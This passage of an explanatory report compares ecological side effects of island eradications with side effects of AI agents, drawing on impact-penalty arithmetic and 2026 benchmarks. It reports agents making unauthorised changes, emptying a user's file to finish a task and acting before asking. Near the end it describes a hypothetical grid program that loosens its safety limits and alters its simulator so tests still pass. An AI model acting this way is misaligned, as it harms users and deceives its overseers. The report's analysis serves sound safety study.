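| Remove cats and rabbits | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

If the system maximises birds minus cost, doing nothing scores 20, removing the cats scores 55, and removing both cats and rabbits scores 35. The system therefore removes only the cats, and the rabbits eat the plants. This plan scores higher than removing both only because it costs 20 less.

If the score also includes a penalty of *λ* for each unit of change in vegetation from the inaction baseline, removing only the cats scores 55 − 50*λ*, because it changes vegetation by 50. The joint plan changes it by 10 and scores 35 − 10*λ*, while doing nothing still scores 20. The joint plan scores highest if *λ* is between 0.5 and 1.5. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

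| What the penalty counts | Cats only | Cats and rabbits | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in vegetation | *λ* below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
| Change in vegetation and rabbits | Below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.25 | Above 0.25 |
| Change in vegetation, rabbits and cats | Below 0.14 | Never | Above 0.14 |
| Loss of vegetation only | Below 0.4 | Above 0.4 | Never |

A system that is penalised for changes in vegetation, rabbits and cats never chooses the joint plan, which is the one most people would want. The joint plan beats removing the cats alone only if *λ* is above 0.22, and it beats doing nothing only if *λ* is below 0.09.

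### Restoration is a large impact

The joint plan changes vegetation, rabbits and cats by 160 in total, and 150 of that comes from removing cats and rabbits, so the penalty is large because the plan succeeds. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about a chemical plant. A system penalised for the weight of the waste it releases may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more of a harmless gas such as oxygen.

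Penalising only losses fixes this if the penalty counts only vegetation. But if it counts losses of vegetation, cats and rabbits, both removal plans incur a penalty of 150*λ*, so the cheaper one always beats the joint plan. The penalty works only if the designers specify that a loss of plants matters and a loss of rabbits does not, and in that case they could have put vegetation in the objective instead.

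Amodei and colleagues also warned that an impact measure may be very sensitive to how designers describe the world and measure the distance between its states. For example, if the system counted rabbits one by one and vegetation as a percentage, changes in rabbit numbers would far outweigh changes in everything else.

Choosing *λ* is also risky. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the system does something useful. When the penalty counts vegetation, rabbits and cats, the first thing the system does that looks useful is remove only the cats. When it counts vegetation and rabbits, a safe range exists but is easy to miss, because lowering *λ* from 0.3 to 0.2 takes the system straight from doing nothing to the harmful plan. Lindner and colleagues describe this danger in general terms, citing earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein.

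One reply from defenders is that the reward in the example is too small. If each bird counts double, the joint plan wins when *λ* is between 0.22 and 0.34, even with the penalty on vegetation, rabbits and cats. This is a fair point, and the "never" in the table does depend on the numbers. But the designers would still have to find that range before the system acted with a value outside it.

Turner and colleagues could also reply that their method measures what a system can still achieve rather than raw changes in numbers. That helps when an action removes options, as driving a species to extinction does. But clearing an island of cats and rabbits makes it easier to have many birds and thick grass, so a measure that penalises gains in ability would penalise the plan. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can hinder desirable change.

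Another weakness of reachability here is that it measures whether a change can be reversed rather than whether it is bad. Macquarie's tussock grass grew back once the rabbits had gone, so a version that ignored how long recovery took might have assigned little penalty to the damage.

### Doing nothing as a standard

The inaction baseline works badly when things are already getting worse, as they were on Macquarie once the virus began to run out. Suppose that vegetation on the invented island would fall to 40 if the system did nothing. Removing only the cats leaves vegetation at 30, which is now just 10 from the baseline, while the joint plan raises it to 90, which is 50 away. The joint plan therefore gets the larger penalty even though it saves the plants, and no value of *λ* makes the system choose it. A starting-state baseline would favour the joint plan here, but it would also penalise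 natural changes that people might welcome, such as grass regrowing on its own.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use inaction differently, as the line between benefit and harm, so a system does no wrong by ending up far above it. To judge how serious a harm is, they compare it with a second value, roughly that of a world whose state is unrelated to what people want.

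Suppose people value birds plus vegetation minus cost. In the original example, doing nothing is worth 100, removing only the cats 85 and the joint plan 125. If an island in some arbitrary state were worth 0, removing only the cats would move the island 15% of the way from 100 to 0, which is harmful but far from catastrophic. This measure treats restoration correctly, but only because it uses what people actually value, which the designers had failed to write down, so it is more useful for analysing failures than for steering a system.

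In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that earlier measures are based on what the agent can do rather than what people can do. They propose that a system should preserve and increase people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. On this view, bringing back an island's birds could count as a gain, because people could then enjoy or study them. The proposal is theoretical so far, and wildlife matters in it only to the extent that it serves goals people might have.

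### Links missing from the system's model

An impact measure can penalise only the changes that a system predicts. Suppose the system's model of the invented island has no link between cats and rabbits. The system then predicts that removing the cats will leave vegetation at 80 and rabbits at 50, so a penalty on changes to either is zero whatever the value of *λ*. It removes the cats, and vegetation falls to 30. The penalty can therefore correct a score that leaves out vegetation only if the food web in the system's model includes the link between cats and rabbits.

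A system could learn such effects from experience instead of from a diagram. One of Turner's agents learned this way, but it needed 6,000 practice runs, and a real island allows only one. Practising on a simulated island would help only if the simulation already included the missing link.

It also matters what the model includes. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects only if it changes something on an agreed list, such as a database or a payment record. Such lists are practical for software. In Montana, however, managers stocked shrimp in three lakes and the worst damage was in a fourth, so a list covering only the stocked lakes would have missed it.

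Measuring side effects in too much detail can also be a problem. In a system as sensitive as the weather, almost any action eventually changes almost everything, so the penalty discourages all action. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the action, instead of two exact futures. Ecologists' ensembles of models could supply these probabilities, though they would often be ambiguous.

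Supporters of impact measures have not claimed that these measures are enough on their own. Amodei and colleagues wrote that such methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how a particular system might fail. Krakovna and colleagues described their methods as necessary but not a complete solution.

### Which of the real cases might have gone better

A general penalty on impact would probably have helped most where managers added a species. Putting shrimp into lakes that had none, or devils onto Maria Island, is a large change by almost any measure. Doing nothing was tolerable in both cases, since the kokanee salmon were thriving and zoos already held insurance devils. If the penalty counted the arrival of a new species as a change in itself, it would have applied even if nobody foresaw that the shrimp would starve the salmon.

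The same penalty would have discouraged removing the cats from Macquarie or Marion, where doing nothing was disastrous for seabirds. A penalty strong enough to make an agency hesitate over shrimp might also have stopped most of the island eradications that helped native animals. Penalising the loss of particular native species would have worked much better for islands, but someone would first have had to list those species.

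Lindner and colleagues suggest another use for impact measures that avoids some of these problems. When the system predicts a large impact, it could ask its designers for guidance instead of losing points. It would only have to judge whether a change was large, not whether it was good or bad. Constant questions would be a nuisance in software that acts every second, but conservation agencies make few decisions of this size and take years over them. On Macquarie, a system that had flagged the size of the possible increase in rabbits could have led someone to ask what would control them if the virus ran out.

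## Do AI systems cause side effects today, and how far does the comparison hold?

Language-model agents now answer email, change calendars and edit files for people, so researchers can count their side effects instead of only predicting them. Two tests from late 2026 counted them, one in office work and one in programming. In both, a program checked separately whether the agent had finished its task and whether it had changed something it should have left alone.

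### Extra changes in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 small tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers recorded the result the user wanted and the changes the user had allowed. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault, and an internal ticket about the same fault is open. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and then added an unrequested comment to the ticket. A test that checked only the reply would have counted this as a complete success.

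Over 2,211 runs, the agents met the goal 89.2% of the time and made at least one unauthorised change 15.2% of the time. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Completing tasks and avoiding unauthorised changes were largely separate skills. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met almost the same share of goals, but their rates of unauthorised changes were 7.5% and 23.9%.

The 12.8% figure covers 252 runs that counted as successful but included an unauthorised change, and 192 of them came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. For example, a user might want Alice's email forwarded when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The agent should ask which one, and any change it makes before asking counts as unauthorised. These tasks have no goal for the program to check, so every run counts as successful. On the 156 clear tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised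 change.

Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common where records were linked, as in a recurring meeting or a ticket and an email about the same incident. The published counts suggest a different explanation from the one that applies in a food web, although the pattern looks similar. The last column below can be calculated from the other rates and the number of tasks of each kind.

| Records in the task | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Clear tasks |
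|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Shared with outsiders | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Linked within one tool | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Linked across tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

The difference came entirely from the ambiguous tasks. When the request was clear, agents made no more unauthorised changes among linked records than among stand-alone ones. Links seem to have made agents more likely to guess, perhaps by making it harder to see that a request had two possible meanings.

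The researchers instructed three models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. The instruction reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but it also reduced the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Coding tasks that researchers chose because they go wrong

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write and run computer scripts. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of a second file to a first, without adding the same text again if someone runs it twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, so the merged file was correct but the user lost the original second file.

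The four agents in the main test completed nearly every task, but usually caused the particular harm that the researchers were checking for.

| Agent | Completed | Completed without the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 37.0% |

The 37% average doesn't measure how often agents do harm in everyday use, because the researchers searched for tasks that cause it. They began with 200 harmless tasks. For each one, a model reworded the request slightly, leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a hidden test for a specific harm. A second model then attempted the task. If it did no harm, or failed the task, the first model reworded the request again, up to five versions in all. This produced 1,046 cases in which a model had completed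 the task and caused the harm, and the researchers kept the 150 that scored best for quality. These tasks can't be used to estimate an everyday rate of harm, just as Macquarie Island can't be used to estimate how often eradications go wrong.

The search results are more informative. With GPT-5.5 rewording the requests, the search found a harmful version in 71% of attempts, and in 21% the first version was enough. Many ordinary requests therefore become risky with slight rewording, though nobody knows how often real users write the risky versions. The tasks also led to harmful behavior in four agents not used in the search. Some tasks may be faulty, since human reviewers judged only 84% of a sample of 25 valid.

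### AI in fisheries and conservation

In 2022 most AI in conservation identified animals, mapped land cover or predicted deforestation, according to *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023). A smaller body of work helped managers decide where to send ranger patrols. Programs of the first kind, such as one that recognises elephants in photographs, can't do much harm to an ecosystem. AI and its uses have changed a great deal since 2022, so the paper is a poor guide to what agencies use now.

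Researchers had already tried letting AI make the decisions as well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained a program by trial and error to set yearly quotas for one simulated fish stock. They rewarded the program only for the catch. Over 100 simulated runs, it did about as well as the best possible policy and left slightly more fish in the sea.

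Those extra fish could matter to a predator, but the program's score gave no credit for leaving them. In the logistic model, a fishery that keeps the stock at 55% of its unfished size instead of 50% still gets 99% of the maximum catch. The invented seabird colony would then lose half its birds in 39 years instead of 27. When only the catch is scored, these two outcomes score almost the same, so small accidents of training could decide how fast the colony shrinks. The simulation contained no birds, so its results could not have shown the difference.

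Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also compared the program's quotas with the real catches of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell sharply. The program would have set lower quotas every year and eventually closed the fishery. That might have saved the hake, although this can't be tested. The researchers also raised the possibility that a badly chosen objective could lead such a program to do unexpected damage.

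A program can account for other species if people include them in its objective. Managers of horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, on the US Atlantic coast, have worked on this problem without AI. Shorebirds such as the red knot, which eats the crabs' eggs, declined steeply after crab catches rose in the 1990s. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes proposals for setting the crab quota using counts of both species. As with menhaden and striped bass, people added the second species after noticing a problem.

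The proposals compare only two models of how the crabs and birds interact, because the calculations soon become unmanageable with more. Chapman and colleagues suggest that learning programs could handle more complicated models. That would help managers who know which species to include, but managers would still have to choose the species themselves.

### Where the comparison holds

Measuring only success on the target misses harm in both fields. The eradication of Macquarie's cats would count as a success, and so would the script that completed its task but emptied a file. Each coding task also had a test for only one kind of harm, so other damage went uncounted, just as nobody monitors beetles on most islands. But computers can record every change an agent makes, so a program can find an unwanted one in seconds, whereas measuring the decline of Macquarie's skuas took ten years of counting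 nests.

The comparison between linked records and food webs is weaker. Harm spreads through a food web without further action by the managers. On Macquarie, the grass suffered even though nobody touched it. In the office tests, the agent made every unauthorised change itself. *The Helpful Agent Problem* describes a closer match, in which an agent's edit for one team can cause errors downstream for an absent team.

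The causes of the harm can also differ. Macquarie's managers had foreseen the rabbits but lost their virus supply, whereas an AI system's objective may give it no reason to protect plants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against assuming that every failure comes from an objective that leaves something out, since the fault may lie in what the system learned or in how it carried out the task. The office tests support this caution. The designers instructed every agent to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the agents still acted first in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs.

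People can write down what an AI agent is allowed to do in an office. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes tools with labels that show whether they read, change or destroy something, and which records they affect. A program can then check that an agent asked before deleting a meeting. Nobody could label the removal of cats this way, because the effects depend on the rest of the food web.

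People can disagree even about office permissions, though. Three people judged 106 of the possible changes in SABENCH and reached no majority on 28 of them. A permission also covers only the action itself: sending an email may be allowed, but what the recipient does next can be as hard to predict as what the rabbits will do.

Developers have a large advantage over island managers because they can repeat a task thousands of times on copies of the files and discard any that are damaged. They can't easily use this method to test for effects that take years to appear or depend on how people react.

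### Does a more capable system do less harm?

A more capable system could cause fewer side effects, because it can predict and avoid harm it would otherwise have missed, but it could also cause more, because it can find more extreme ways to raise its score. The invented island from the discussion of impact measures helps show when each happens. Suppose the system's score is birds minus cost, plus *w* for each unit of vegetation. The last plan is new, and only a more capable system would think of it.

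| Plan | Birds | Vegetation | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 + 80*w* |
| Remove cats | 60 | 30 | 5 | 55 + 30*w* |
| Remove cats and rabbits | 60 | 90 | 25 | 35 + 90*w* |
| Remove cats and clear the plants for nests | 70 | 0 | 5 | 65 |

Without the new plan as an option, a system whose model omits the fact that cats eat rabbits predicts that vegetation will stay at 80 if it removes only the cats, so it removes the rabbits as well only if *w* is above 2. A system whose model includes that fact removes both whenever *w* is above ⅓. Better prediction therefore saves the plants when *w* is between ⅓ and 2. Below ⅓ it makes no difference, because the system removes only the cats even when it predicts the damage.

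Once the new plan is available, a system with *w* below ⅓ chooses it and destroys all the vegetation instead of most of it, while a system with a higher *w* and a correct model doesn't choose it. In this example, greater ability helps if the system already gives the plants enough weight, but increases the damage if it doesn't.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a system that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, regardless of how it achieves them. They argue that designers will usually fail to get the weights right. In their account, an incompetent system is fairly safe, since a robot with random settings would just fall over. But a superintelligent robot that maximised a random score might rearrange the world.

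They calculate the least information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to be safe. In the simplest version, each outcome is safe with a small probability *q*, and only a fraction *p* of outcomes turn out to be achievable. If the designers want a safe result with probability *v*, the objective needs at least

*(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]*

bits. The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. Because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, they have to identify about 1/*p* of them.

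With *q* = 0.001 and *v* = 0.9, the bracketed term is 8.5 bits. If one outcome in a million is achievable, the minimum is about a megabyte, which any developer could supply. If one in a trillion is achievable, the minimum is about a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because each outcome is a whole possible future and might take terabytes to describe. But nobody has measured *q* or *p*, so the theorem is more useful for identifying what the danger depends on than for estimating its size.

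The best reply is that the theorem leaves out generalisation. It assumes that learning whether one outcome is good tells the system nothing about any other. Under this assumption, a system that learned not to empty one user's file would have learned nothing about the next file. Real models do generalise, and much of their ability comes from doing so. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups.

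The theorem also assumes that the set of achievable outcomes carries no information about what people want. In their later paper on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues give reasons to doubt a similar assumption. People have changed the world to suit themselves, and they also evolved to suit it, so they want things it already provides, such as oxygen. A capable system could therefore learn a good deal about human preferences by observing the world.

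This reply makes it more plausible that a capable system would know what people want, but it does not show that the system would act on that knowledge. In the island example, whether it does depends on *w*. The theorem also covers only objectives that developers fix in advance, and in practice they can correct an objective as they go. Marklund and colleagues accept this limit and leave open whether a model that has stopped learning behaves as if it were maximising anything. They also prove that a system whose objective contains very little information can still be better than no AI at all, if something limits how hard it pursues that objective.

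The evidence from current agents mildly favours the optimistic view. Claude Opus 5 completed more coding tasks without causing the harm than Opus 4.8 did. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than GPT-5.5 Pro, although that difference could be due to chance. The comparison may overstate the newer models' advantage, because the researchers found the tasks by testing even older models. In the office tests, OpenAI's and Google's larger models made fewer unauthorised changes than their smaller ones, but Anthropic's did not. Google's larger model also asked the most unnecessary questions, so some of its advantage came from caution.

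Better evidence comes from giving the same agents more information. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, an automatic check showed agents the errors their earlier edits had caused elsewhere. With the better of two versions of the check, the share of risky favours that did harm more than halved, to 20.7%. Agents also granted more favours (87%), whereas the penalty for harm had made them grant fewer. These agents must have given the absent teams some weight, because otherwise the information would have made no difference.

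The agents in these tests had little to gain from doing harm. Emptying a file was a careless shortcut, and adding a polite extra comment to a ticket earned nothing. Marklund and colleagues worry about a system that can best raise its score by doing harm. In their example, a program that runs a power grid earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A program that understood the grid better would do this more effectively.
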